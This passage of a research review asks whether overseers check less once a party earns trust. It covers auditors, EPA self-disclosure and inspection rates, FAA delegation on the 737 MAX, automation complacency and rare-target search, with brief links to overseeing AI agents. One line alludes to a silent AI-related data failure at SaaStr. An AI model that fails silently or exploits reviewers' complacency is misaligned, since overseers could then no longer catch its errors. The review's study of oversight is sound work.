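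Auditors trusted a client's managers more after a satisfying experience with the client than after an unsatisfying one, but their trust affected their assessments of fraud risk only after an unsatisfying experience. Kerler and Killough concluded that auditors can remain sceptical after good experiences with a client, whatever they believe about its managers' honesty. They also tested whether auditors' moral reasoning affected their trust, on the view that trusting a client too much is an ethical failing, and found no relationship.

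The result after a satisfying experience is encouraging, but it does not fully support the conclusion. Among auditors who had all had a good experience, those with more trust did not assess the risk differently from those with less. But if the good experience had raised everyone's trust and lowered everyone's assessment of risk by the same amount, trust and assessed risk would be unrelated within the group, even though the whole group had become less suspicious. Comparing the assessments of auditors who had good experiences with those of auditors who had bad ones is more relevant.

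The sample was also small for a finding of no effect. If half of the 89 auditors had the satisfying experience, a true correlation of 0.2 between trust and assessed risk in that group would have reached statistical significance only about one time in four. An earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Auditors' Trust in Client Management on Auditors' Judgments*, reported a simpler pattern, in which auditors who trusted management more assessed fraud risk as lower.

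Good and bad experiences may still affect auditors differently. Harding argues that trust and distrust are separate feelings, not opposite ends of one scale, and that distrust may matter more for scepticism. If so, a bad audit would put auditors on guard, but a good one would not lower their normal caution. Overseers would then increase their checking after bad reports more readily than they reduce it after good ones, and earned trust would be less dangerous than the standards imply.

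The experiment could not settle this, partly because an audit can be satisfying even when the accounts are inaccurate. Managers can make an audit pleasant by having the documents ready and answering questions politely, which may give an auditor a high opinion of them but little evidence about their honesty. An assessment of fraud risk also doesn't measure how much an auditor checks, since an auditor may assess the risk as high and then accept a manager's explanation, or assess it as low and still count the stock. Finally, one case about one past audit is too little repetition to produce habituation.

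In *Trust and Professional Skepticism in the Relationship between Auditors and Clients*, Aschauer, Fink and colleagues (2017) contrast this experiment with one by Beaulieu (2001), in which trust did have a negative effect on auditors' judgments of risk. But Beaulieu studied the integrity of new clients, who have no record with the auditor, so the study is closer to the work on disposition than to a test of earned trust.

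### Can trust and scepticism rise together?

Aschauer and colleagues argue that an auditor can trust a client and still be sceptical. Most of the seven auditors and five people from client companies they interviewed saw no conflict between the two. One auditor described running extra checks on every piece of information when a client was very open, to keep a critical distance. A head of accounting said she could raise sensitive problems in her own books because she did not fear the auditor would use them against her. Trust might also reduce time-consuming conflict and leave more time for the audit.

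Harding and colleagues support the point about openness. They warn that companies may withhold information from auditors who distrust them too much, so an overseer who becomes more suspicious may receive worse reports. But greater openness helps only if the auditor keeps checking, since a client can be frank about small problems without mentioning a large one. The interviews are weak evidence that auditors do keep checking, because auditors have an obvious interest in believing that trust does not compromise them. One finance chief, however, said that an auditor had lost their scepticism through staleness.

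In a larger test, Aschauer and colleagues surveyed pairs of auditors and clients in Germany in 2012. Each auditor rated the integrity and goodwill of the client's chief executive or finance chief, and the client rated the auditor's scepticism. Across the 233 complete pairs, they reported that clients rated auditors who were more trusting as more sceptical. The effect was modest, as an increase of one standard deviation in trust went with a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation in perceived scepticism.

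Having clients rate auditors avoids relying on auditors to rate themselves, but clients see only part of an audit. They generally do not know which records the auditor examined after questioning them, which doubts the auditor kept private or which explanations the auditor accepted too easily. Most of the items clients rated also described personality. The table lists the items with their *loadings*, which measure how strongly each item relates to the common trait that the researchers called scepticism.

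| What the client rated about the auditor | Loading |
|---|---|
| Likes to understand the reasons for other people's behaviour | 0.83 |
| Is self-confident | 0.73 |
| Tends to accept immediately what others say (presumably scored in reverse) | 0.71 |
| Finds learning exciting | 0.56 |
| Takes time over decisions | 0.48 |
| Frequently questions things seen or heard | 0.47 |

Frequent questioning, the item closest to the ordinary meaning of scepticism, has the lowest loading. Aschauer and colleagues used a scoring method that counted interest in other people's reasons more than four times as much as frequent questioning. An understanding, confident and curious auditor could score highly without verifying much.

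Such an auditor is also likely to be popular, which suggests another explanation for the result. When an auditor and a client get on well, the auditor may report trusting the client, and the client may rate the auditor highly on everything, including scepticism. Aschauer and colleagues acknowledge this *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality affects judgments of others, but only as something that may strengthen the link between trust and scepticism. It could also make a link appear where none exists. As a second measure, they asked clients how likely the auditor was to detect manipulated accounts and got a similar result, but the halo effect could have influenced those answers too.

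The study's published numbers also appear inconsistent. It separates trust in a manager's integrity and goodwill from confidence in the manager's ability, and constructs the two scores to be uncorrelated. Before any adjustment, the correlation with perceived scepticism was −0.09 for trust and 0.28 for confidence. In the main regression, which adjusts for factors such as age and firm size, the coefficients are 0.24 for trust and −0.06 for confidence. Adjustment can reverse a relationship, but the other factors were only weakly correlated with trust, and none was statistically significant. The numbers would be consistent if two labels had been swapped in one of the tables. In that case, the positive result might belong to confidence in managers' competence, and the survey would not support the claim about trust.

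Even if the labels are correct, the sample favours good relationships. Aschauer and colleagues telephoned 6,500 auditors, and fewer than 4% of the calls led to a matched pair. They note that breaches of trust very likely end a relationship, which would remove the worst cases before the survey began. They also caution that trust does not protect against collusion in individual cases.

The auditors had worked with their clients for about eight years on average, and those with longer relationships did not receive lower scores for scepticism. Aschauer and colleagues use their findings to argue against forcing auditors to rotate between clients. But the length of a relationship does not measure how often anyone verified the client's reports or how accurate those reports were.

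Two other studies of real relationships suggest the opposite. Aschauer and colleagues report that Bamber and Iyer (2007) found that auditors at the largest firms who identified more closely with a client were more likely to accept its preferred accounting treatment. Svanberg and Öhman (2015) found the same at other firms. Aschauer and colleagues reply that such identification may involve adopting the client's point of view, whereas trust means believing that the client is honest and well-meaning. The distinction is reasonable in principle but may be hard to maintain in practice. Aschauer and colleagues themselves call the trust they study "identification-based", and one of their interviewees described it as becoming "brothers in mind".

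### Friends on the audit committee

Committee members may also be lenient with a chief executive for reasons unrelated to past reports. *The audit committee* (Bruynseels and Cardinaels, 2014) examined American listed companies from 2004 to 2008, after legislation tightened the rules on committees' independence. Companies whose committee members had friendship ties to the chief executive bought fewer audit services and managed their earnings more. Their auditors were less likely to warn that the company might not survive, or to report weaknesses in its internal controls.

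According to Accounting Today's *Study*, the research covered about 2,000 companies, and in almost 40% of them at least one audit committee member had a social tie to the chief executive. On average, nearly half of the committee members in those companies had one. Bruynseels and Cardinaels used a commercial database of business leaders' profiles to identify friendships from shared involvement in bodies such as private clubs, cultural organisations and charities, but they did not observe how close any two people were.

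Companies with friendship ties had more earnings management, and their auditors were more likely to report control weaknesses late. Both findings count against the possibility that auditors gave fewer warnings because these companies had fewer problems.

Shared employers and shared education, by contrast, had no significant effect. A former colleague usually knows more about a chief executive's professional conduct than a fellow club member does. If committee members demanded less because they knew of a good record, ties from work should have weakened oversight at least as much as friendship did. Reluctance to spoil a relationship therefore explains the results better than earned trust does.

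However, friendship may not be the cause of the weaker oversight. Bruynseels and Cardinaels suggest that chief executives who want to control the quality of financial reporting may prefer to recruit their friends to the committee. The friendships would then partly reflect the chief executive's intentions, and replacing the friends with strangers might improve oversight less than one would expect from the figures.

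### What a test of earned trust would need

One experiment gives fairly direct evidence that good experiences increase auditors' trust, but it concerned satisfaction rather than verified accuracy. It is much less certain that greater trust leads to less checking. Rose and colleagues found a similar effect for trusting dispositions and Bruynseels and Cardinaels found one for friendship, but Kerler and Killough found none where earned trust should have produced it. None of these studies followed overseers through a series of reports, recording which ones they verified and how many they checked afterwards.

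An experiment could compare how auditors treat two fictional finance chiefs who are equally pleasant and cooperative. Over several rounds, auditors would check one chief's figures and find them accurate, while the other chief would have no track record. The researchers would then plant the same misstatement in both sets of accounts and measure how many records the auditors opened and how often they found it. In some cases, the finance chief would have a large bonus at stake. Opening fewer records for the chief with the proven track record would be justified if auditors returned to full checking when the bonus appeared. If they continued to check less despite the bonus, they would be showing the failure that SAS 99 was written to prevent.

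Without such a test, the best argument for the standards' rule on past honesty is that ordinary audits are poor at detecting fraud, so even a long clean record gives auditors little reason to relax. That argument holds whether or not auditors ask less of managers they trust.

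## Do regulators inspect companies less when they report their own violations?

The auditing studies rarely recorded how much anyone checked. But environmental agencies log their inspections, and one American programme lets researchers compare inspections before and after a company reports its own violation.

The programme is the Audit Policy, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in December 1995 and which Friesen modelled. An EPA penalty includes one part that takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule and another that punishes it. The policy waived only the punitive part for companies that reported and corrected their own violations. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists nine conditions for a full waiver. Among other things, the company had to find the violation through a systematic audit or similar programme, disclose it within 21 days and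 before the agency announced any inspection, and normally correct it within 60 days. Violations that caused serious harm or repeated a recent violation did not qualify.

*Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) found that 97% of the disclosures made under the policy from 2001 to 2005 that had penalty data ended in a complete waiver. But few companies used the policy. In 2005, about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities that the EPA regulated disclosed a violation.

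The EPA did not promise fewer inspections to companies that reported their own violations, although it said it might make facilities that audited themselves a lower priority for inspection. Its staff disagreed about how to interpret disclosures. One inspector told Toffel and Short (*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, 2008) that she would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed. Another said he would be more suspicious, since a facility that makes mistakes in one area probably makes them elsewhere. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag".

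### What happened to inspections

Toffel and Short studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities that disclosed their own violations had usually faced more scrutiny beforehand than others, so Toffel and Short matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had exactly the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The resulting sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed violations. They followed each facility from two years before the disclosure to five years after it, and compared the change in inspections among disclosers with the change among their matches. A general cut in inspections would affect both groups, so it would not distort the comparison.

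After disclosing, facilities had 17% fewer inspections a year than the comparison predicted. Toffel and Short then split the facilities into two groups: those with no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before, and those with at least one. They used the same groups when they analyzed accidental releases of toxic chemicals, their measure of whether the disclosers had improved.

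| Facilities that disclosed | Change in inspections | Change in accidental releases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Clean record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one recent violation or enforcement action | No measurable change | 7% fewer, which could be chance |

The reduction was modest in absolute terms. Facilities in the sample averaged 0.64 inspections a year, so a 17% cut meant about one fewer inspection per facility every nine years. Disclosers and their matches had followed similar trends before the disclosure, so the fall is less likely to be a continuation of an earlier one. But matching cannot rule out another change that happened at the same time, such as the arrival of a new manager who both disclosed the violation and got on better with the inspectors.

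Stafford's 2007 study of hazardous waste found a much larger effect. It covered about 631,000 facilities, 325 of which had disclosed a violation in 2001, and examined which ones regulators inspected in 2002. On average, disclosure reduced the chance of an inspection by four-fifths. For a facility with typical characteristics, the chance fell from 1.87% to 0.04%.

The two studies also disagree about facilities with poor records. Toffel and Short found no measurable drop in inspections when these facilities disclosed violations, but Stafford estimated that they benefited the most. A typical facility with at least one violation in the previous five years had an estimated 15.33% chance of inspection if it did not disclose a violation and about a 0.08% chance if it did.

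Stafford's estimates depend on a stronger assumption, that state laws giving disclosers immunity from civil penalties affect disclosure but not inspections. Stafford used differences in these laws to separate cause from effect, since facilities that expect an inspection are more likely to disclose. States that protect disclosers might also be gentler with industry in other ways, although Stafford found no direct link between the laws and inspections. Among the largest waste producers, the laws did not measurably predict disclosure, and the estimated effect of disclosure on inspections was only weakly significant. The finding that inspections fell is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much they fell. The studies also covered different laws and periods, so regulators of air pollution and hazardous waste may have treated bad records differently.

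### Did the disclosers deserve lighter inspection?

To find out whether disclosers had improved, Toffel and Short counted "one-time releases" at 5,582 facilities. In these releases, toxic chemicals escape because of something outside normal production, such as a ruptured tank. Disclosers had about 0.35 fewer releases a year than the comparison predicted, against an average of 1.7 a year in the sample before disclosure. Both releases and inspections clearly fell only at facilities with clean records, so Toffel and Short concluded that regulators were good at telling which disclosers to trust.

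In the version published three years later under the same title, Toffel and Short (2011) reported that disclosers had improved their compliance as well as their environmental performance. They took this as a sign that the lighter enforcement "was warranted".

That conclusion depends on release counts from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which facilities must report their own emissions. In *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, Stafford (2005) points out that a company under such a duty decides both whether to report and whether to report correctly. If inspections encourage careful reporting, then fewer inspections could lower the number of reported releases without lowering the number of actual ones. A plant manager who expects no inspection has less reason to make sure that a small leak on the night shift is recorded. If each facility failed to record one release every three years,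 that would account for a fall of about 0.35 a year.

The reported releases could also understate the true improvement. A company that starts auditing itself may notice leaks it used to miss, and many of the companies that disclosed violations had admitted to failures in reporting releases. Once they began to file complete reports, their recorded releases would rise even if nothing else changed. The inspections that became less frequent also enforced a different law from the one that requires release reports, so losing one visit in nine years may have had little effect on those reports.

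The figures are some evidence that disclosers with clean records improved, but nobody had verified the improvement independently. Compliance records cannot verify it, because inspectors find fewer violations when they make fewer visits. Surprise inspections at a random sample of disclosers, or air monitors that the companies did not run, would be a much better test. The evidence that regulators sorted the disclosers well is weaker still, because the difference between the two groups' changes in releases was only borderline significant.

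A clean record may also be weak evidence of compliance. In Stafford's data on hazardous waste, 95% of facilities had no detected violation in five years, but 89% had no inspection in that time. Most of the clean records therefore showed only that no inspector had come. Facilities in the Clean Air Act study were inspected more often, so their records were better evidence.

### What companies chose to disclose

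Whether an admission deserves credit depends partly on what was admitted. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared violations disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy between 1994 and 1999 with those in the agency's ordinary cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17% of the others. The average fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation before any reduction, compared with $17,800 in ordinary cases that the agency handled itself and over $527,000 in those that went to court.

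One of the policy's best-known successes fits this pattern. The EPA publicised 600 violations that the telephone company GTE had disclosed at 314 facilities. Of these violations, 511 were failures to tell state agencies and local fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Such notices can matter a great deal to firefighters, but they are not evidence about what a company emits.

The policy's own rules offer an innocent explanation. Let F be the total fine, s the share of it that is punitive, and q the chance that the regulator will find the violation anyway. A company that discloses pays only the part that the policy does not waive, (1 − s)F. A company that stays silent expects to pay qF. Disclosure is therefore cheaper when

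s > 1 − q

Whether disclosure pays depends on the share of the fine that the policy waives, not on the size of the fine. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices. The punitive part of its fine, which the policy waives, was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, so disclosure paid as long as GTE thought the chance of discovery was above 2%. If a company's savings from not installing pollution controls make up half of its fine, disclosure pays only when the chance of discovery is above 50%. Companies would therefore report mostly paperwork failures, even if none of them was trying to mislead anyone.

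Pfaff and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that some companies disclosed minor violations as "red herrings" to distract the agency from serious ones. They present this as speculation, and their data cannot show why companies disclosed.

Stafford's 2008 model shows how disclosing some violations could help a company get away with others. It distinguishes inadvertent violations, such as an accidental spill, from deliberate ones, such as sending hazardous waste to an ordinary landfill to save money. In the model, a company can disclose only inadvertent violations, but regulators then inspect it less, which makes both kinds harder to detect. The company may therefore use disclosure as a substitute for obeying the rules. Depending on the costs of each, disclosure and deliberate compliance can also increase together.

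As far as the figures on releases can be trusted, they suggest that companies with clean records did not widely use red herrings. The risk is greater among companies with poor records, where Toffel and Short found no clear improvement. If regulators relaxed their scrutiny of these companies as much as Stafford estimates, they did so where it was least justified. Stafford's 2005 study is another reason for caution, since it compared compliance with hazardous waste rules before and after the Audit Policy and found that the federal policy had no significant effect.

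### The candour dilemma

When a company reports its own violation, the regulator has to decide whether to inspect that company more often, less often or as often as before, and companies will learn from the decision.

Companies may stop looking for violations, or stop reporting them, if admitting them brings more trouble than silence. In the 1990s the brewer Coors audited its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that beer spilled during production was causing illegal emissions of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure, although regulators would probably never have discovered the problem themselves. Companies learned from cases like this not to look, and several states responded by passing laws that kept audits confidential or protected companies that disclosed. Extra inspections can discourage reporting just as fines do. If they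 cost a company more than it saves through the waiver, the company will keep quiet, and the regulator will receive less candid reports.

Suppose that admissions bring lighter inspection. A company would avoid the punitive half of its fine by disclosing a violation, and it sees a 10% chance of discovery if it stays silent. With a $100,000 fine, disclosure would cost it $50,000 and silence would cost $10,000 on average, so it would disclose only if lighter inspection were worth more than $40,000 to it. With a $1,000 fine, lighter inspection would need to be worth only more than $400. If any disclosure earns the same relief, a company that wants fewer inspections should admit to the smallest violation it can find.

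The EPA's official position came close to a third option: reduce the penalty for the disclosed violation, but inspect the company as often as before. This removes both incentives, but it is hard to maintain. Inspectors have discretion, and about half the states told the EPA that they lacked the resources for all the inspections they had committed to. An overstretched inspector will naturally skip a company that seems to be policing itself. Sometimes that is the right decision, because a disclosure can be evidence of good conduct, and ignoring it would waste inspections that could go to a worse company.

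Lighter inspection can also reduce disclosure, because inspections are part of what prompts companies to disclose. Toffel and Short cite their earlier research linking disclosure to recent inspections and enforcement actions. Stafford similarly found that facilities with no inspection in five years were less likely to disclose, and that frequently inspected ones were more likely to. This may be partly because inspected facilities know about more of their violations, but the results are also consistent with fear of discovery. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies were more likely to keep promises to police themselves when regulators monitored them heavily, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with poor compliance histories were less likely to keep them.

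The formula above gives a rough idea of how much a drop in inspections might discourage disclosure. If the chance of discovery is 10%, a company gains by disclosing any violation for which at least 90% of the fine is punitive. If violations are discovered only through inspections, the 17% cut that Toffel and Short found would lower that chance to 8.3% and raise the threshold only slightly, to about 92%. A four-fifths cut, as in Stafford's study, would lower the chance to 2% and raise the threshold to 98%, which would have left even GTE with little reason to disclose.

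A modest reduction in inspections for disclosers with verified good records therefore seems defensible, but a near-exemption would remove much of the reason to disclose anything serious. Stafford suggests that the EPA could attract more disclosures by telling companies that disclosure usually leads to fewer inspections, but warns that this could also attract more strategic disclosures. The companies in these studies had no such promise, so their good results may not carry over to a programme that makes one. Overseers face the same choice when AI labs publish their own incidents.

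### When a company does the regulator's checking

Some regulators promise to inspect certain companies less. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration exempts companies from routine inspections if they have comprehensive safety programmes and low injury rates. Toffel and Short note that this exemption programme had existed since 1982, yet in 2004 congressional auditors found that the agency still lacked the data to assess it fully.

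Aviation regulators have gone further and delegated some of the checking. American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a new aircraft on its behalf. The FAA relied heavily on this arrangement when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and eventually delegated approval of the safety assessments that covered MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. False sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

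Boeing changed MCAS during development so that it worked at low speeds and could move the tail about four times as far. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not and were relying on an outdated description of the aircraft.

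The final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, also from 2020, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, including the result of a 2012 simulator test. In that test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". The committee concluded that the system of delegation created inherent conflicts of interest because the FAA's representatives inside Boeing were Boeing employees.

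It is hard to tell from this case how much earned trust mattered, because the FAA would have relied on manufacturers to some extent whatever it thought of their records. Congress had encouraged delegation for years, and the FAA did not have enough specialists to do all the work itself. But delegation removed a safeguard that the EPA kept. An EPA inspector who visited a trusted company less often could still find a fault on the next visit. Where the FAA had delegated an approval to Boeing and did not examine the work itself, it received another report from Boeing instead of an independent check.

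## Does reliable automation make people miss its failures?

Inspection records show how often an overseer looked, but not how closely. Psychologists have studied how closely people look by giving them a machine that does most of a job correctly and counting how many of its failures they catch. The machine has no motives, and people use it for hours rather than years, so these experiments mainly test how a machine's track record affects people's attention.

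### Steady reliability in a flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Each person tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched the aircraft's gauges for malfunctions. The person had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

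*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report by the same group, describes the procedure in detail for a run with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers told participants to focus on the two manual jobs but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

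For participants with constant reliability, the automation caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block or nine in every block, and left the rest to them. For participants with alternating reliability, it switched between 14 and nine every block. In the first block, the two groups did not clearly differ. In all 11 later blocks, the alternating group did better, and after the fourth block it caught over 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed. In the 1993 paper, the average detection rates were 82% with alternating reliability and 33% with constant reliability.

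The 1992 report explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. Someone who first encounters a machine in a routine setting forms an opinion of it, and every later encounter of the same kind reinforces that opinion. If the machine works well for ten minutes and badly for the next ten, the person doesn't settle on an opinion. The researchers also ruled out several other explanations, since the two groups had similar detection rates when monitoring by hand, responded equally fast, and did equally well at tracking and fuel management.

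However, the level of reliability made no measurable difference. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block were no more alert than people whose automation missed two. If a good record caused complacency, the first group should have been much more watchful. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people stop paying attention to a machine that never changes than that they relax because it works well. But the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, since it involved only six people on each side if the groups were equal in size.

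### A single failure after a long good run

Most automation in use fails far less often than the simulator's did. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested more realistic levels of reliability in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and the researchers measured whether they noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability increased, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse with experience and was poorest on the displays that required the most thought. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to cover the same two studies. It also reports that people with more trust and confidence in the automation, by their own account, were worse at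 monitoring overall.

These results bear most directly on the worry about earned trust, since a better record went with more trust and less vigilance. But a more reliable system also gives people fewer failures to find. Someone who misses the only failure in three sessions may have trusted the system too much, or may have stopped expecting to find anything. Trust may also affect behaviour less than people's ratings of it suggest. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports only a modest correlation between trusting automation and following its advice, as earlier studies had found.

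*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) found almost no effect of reliability. In the experiment, 96 people monitored three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected failures at about the same rate on all three, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention almost equally. The researchers concluded that people who monitor several automated displays tend to form one level of trust for the whole system. If reviewers treat a group of AI agents this way, the good record of most of them could lead reviewers to trust a bad one. Participants were also about 2.5 times as likely to overlook a failure when the automation stayed silent, as it did in the data failure at SaaStr, as when it gave a false alarm.

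Recent driving studies followed people for longer. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) put 45 people in a simulator for five 25-minute drives, a day or two apart. The car steered, braked and obeyed traffic lights, but the driver had to keep watching the road. A camera system warned anyone who looked away for more than five seconds. At some point, the automation failed to respond to a situation while its display still showed it as active. In the first of the two studies, the automation otherwise worked without interruption. Nkusi and colleagues found the number of dangerous responses to such failures alarming, given that the camera system was there to keep drivers attentive.

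In the second study, the car sometimes detected that it had reached a limit and asked the driver to take over, four seconds before the automation switched off. These requests kept drivers' attention on the road and improved their reactions to the unannounced failure. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that drivers adapt mainly to events like these, and less to how long they use the system. That fits the flight simulator result, where people watched more carefully when the automation's performance visibly changed. However, the two driving studies recruited their participants separately, so some of the difference in results may come from differences between the drivers.

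A failure may not keep people alert for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving experiment from December 2025, trust fell after the automation first failed, but began to recover within ten seconds of the end of the second failure. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, also from 2025, found that the automation's initial reliability affected people's trust in it, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability. An overseer who forms an opinion of an AI agent in its first week might similarly be slow to revise it after an update.

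### Competing tasks and wrong advice

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also ran a version in which watching the automation was the only task. People then detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. Trust alone is therefore unlikely to explain why people missed failures when they had other tasks, since the automation was no less reliable when they had only it to watch.

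*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews such experiments and concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. In the simulator, people attended to the joystick because neglecting it had an immediate and visible effect. Neglecting the gauges usually had no effect, because the automation corrected most of the faults. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it.

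Pilots' own accounts are consistent with this explanation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of incidents that pilots and others reported to an American aviation safety system between 1986 and 1992. Distraction by another task was the most common reason for failing to monitor something, ahead of over-reliance on automation. But pilots may find distraction easier to admit than over-reliance, and someone who trusts the automation is probably easier to distract from monitoring it.

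*Automation bias* is a related problem in which a person follows an automated aid's wrong recommendation, or fails to act because the aid gave no warning. Complacency concerns how well people watch a process rather than the decisions they make with an aid's help, but the two problems overlap when someone accepts advice without checking it.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experimental task that shows the overlap. Participants supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something breaks, an automated aid names the cause, such as a leaking valve. Participants can verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. Each reading appears only after a mouse click, so the researchers can record exactly how much of the necessary evidence each person looked at.

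In two earlier studies with this task, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, and skipping readings was more common among people who had never seen the aid fail. But a minority accepted the diagnosis even after opening every relevant reading. Manzey and colleagues suggest, from their own second experiment, that some people notice the contradiction and decide to believe the aid, while others look at the contradictory reading without taking it in, which they call "looking-but-not-seeing".

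The same experiment found that a failure of the aid affected people more than a run of good performance did. This supports Harding's suggestion that auditors' distrust after a bad experience may be stronger than their relaxation after a good one.

### Moray's objection

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Complacency means checking less than one should, and a detection rate does not show how much someone should have checked. A reliable system needs only occasional checks, so even someone who checks it as often as they should will miss some failures.

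In the flight simulator, the whole difference between the groups could come from how often people looked at the gauges. A malfunction lasted ten seconds if nobody corrected it. Someone who looks every 30 seconds, and recognises every malfunction in view, will catch one in three, which is the rate people achieved with constant reliability. Someone who looks every 12 seconds will catch about 83%, close to the rate with alternating reliability. The instructions, as the 1992 report describes them, set no penalty for missing a malfunction, so a participant who had been told to focus on other tasks could reasonably have looked every 30 seconds.

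This defence has two problems. People with alternating reliability caught far more malfunctions without doing measurably worse at tracking or fuel management, so the extra looks seem to have interfered little with their other tasks. The defence also doesn't explain why people did so badly when the automation consistently missed seven malfunctions in every block. They had more to gain from looking than people with alternating reliability, who had an average of 4.5 to catch. Moray's argument can justify more frequent looks by the alternating group, because information about a changing system goes out of date, as in the inspection model of Varas and colleagues. But it doesn't explain why people with consistently poor automation should look so seldom.

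*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests the objection more formally by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind and comparing it with data from an earlier experiment. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, but people with constant, highly reliable automation used a less efficient one, which counts against Moray. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The 1992 results partly fit this pattern, since the detection rate with constant reliability stayed low while the other group's improved. The constant-reliability group may never have learned to watch the gauges well, in which case they had little vigilance to lose through trust. Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring declined with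 experience is evidence against this explanation.

An experiment can answer Moray's objection only if it records what people look at as well as what they miss. It should also tell participants how much harm a missed failure does compared with the effort of a check, so that researchers can calculate how much checking would be best. The life-support task meets the first requirement. It also produces cases to which the objection does not apply, because a person who opens every relevant reading and still accepts a wrong diagnosis has already made the effort that rare checking is meant to save.

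### Rare faults are easy to miss

People also miss rare things when they work without automation. In a *visual search* task, people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in their artificial baggage-screening task increased fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

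The effect matters in medicine because radiologists routinely look for rare things. Screening finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but these figures do not separate the effect of rarity from the difficulty of spotting the targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, notes that drivers also overlook more road hazards when they are rare.

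Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In this literature, miss rates rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when researchers make the target rarer and change nothing else. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Rarity had little consistent effect on people's ability to tell a target from a harmless object, but it made them require more evidence before reporting a target. The size of this increase is uncertain, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data.

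A searcher can reasonably require more evidence before reporting a rare target. If p is the share of images that contain a target, a searcher who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report one only when what they see is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely with a target present as without one. That ratio is 1 when half the images contain a target and 9 when a tenth do. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, which models such decisions mathematically, a searcher who misses 11% of targets at 50% prevalence would miss about 36% at 10%, without being careless. That increase is similar to the one in the experiments. But the calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is nine times worse, the ratio at 10% prevalence returns to 1, and the searcher should not become more cautious about reporting targets.

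Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation for why people miss rare targets. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, with a target present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. But researchers can't assign people to let their minds wander, so something else, such as tiredness, might have caused both the wandering and the misses.

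Both explanations may be right under different conditions. Dewis and colleagues gave participants no feedback, whereas Caruso and colleagues found that the amount of evidence people required shifted more when they were told after every search whether they were correct. In a medical experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, experts and novices looked for blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. When the cells were rare, both groups became more reluctant to report them if they received feedback, but neither changed measurably without it.

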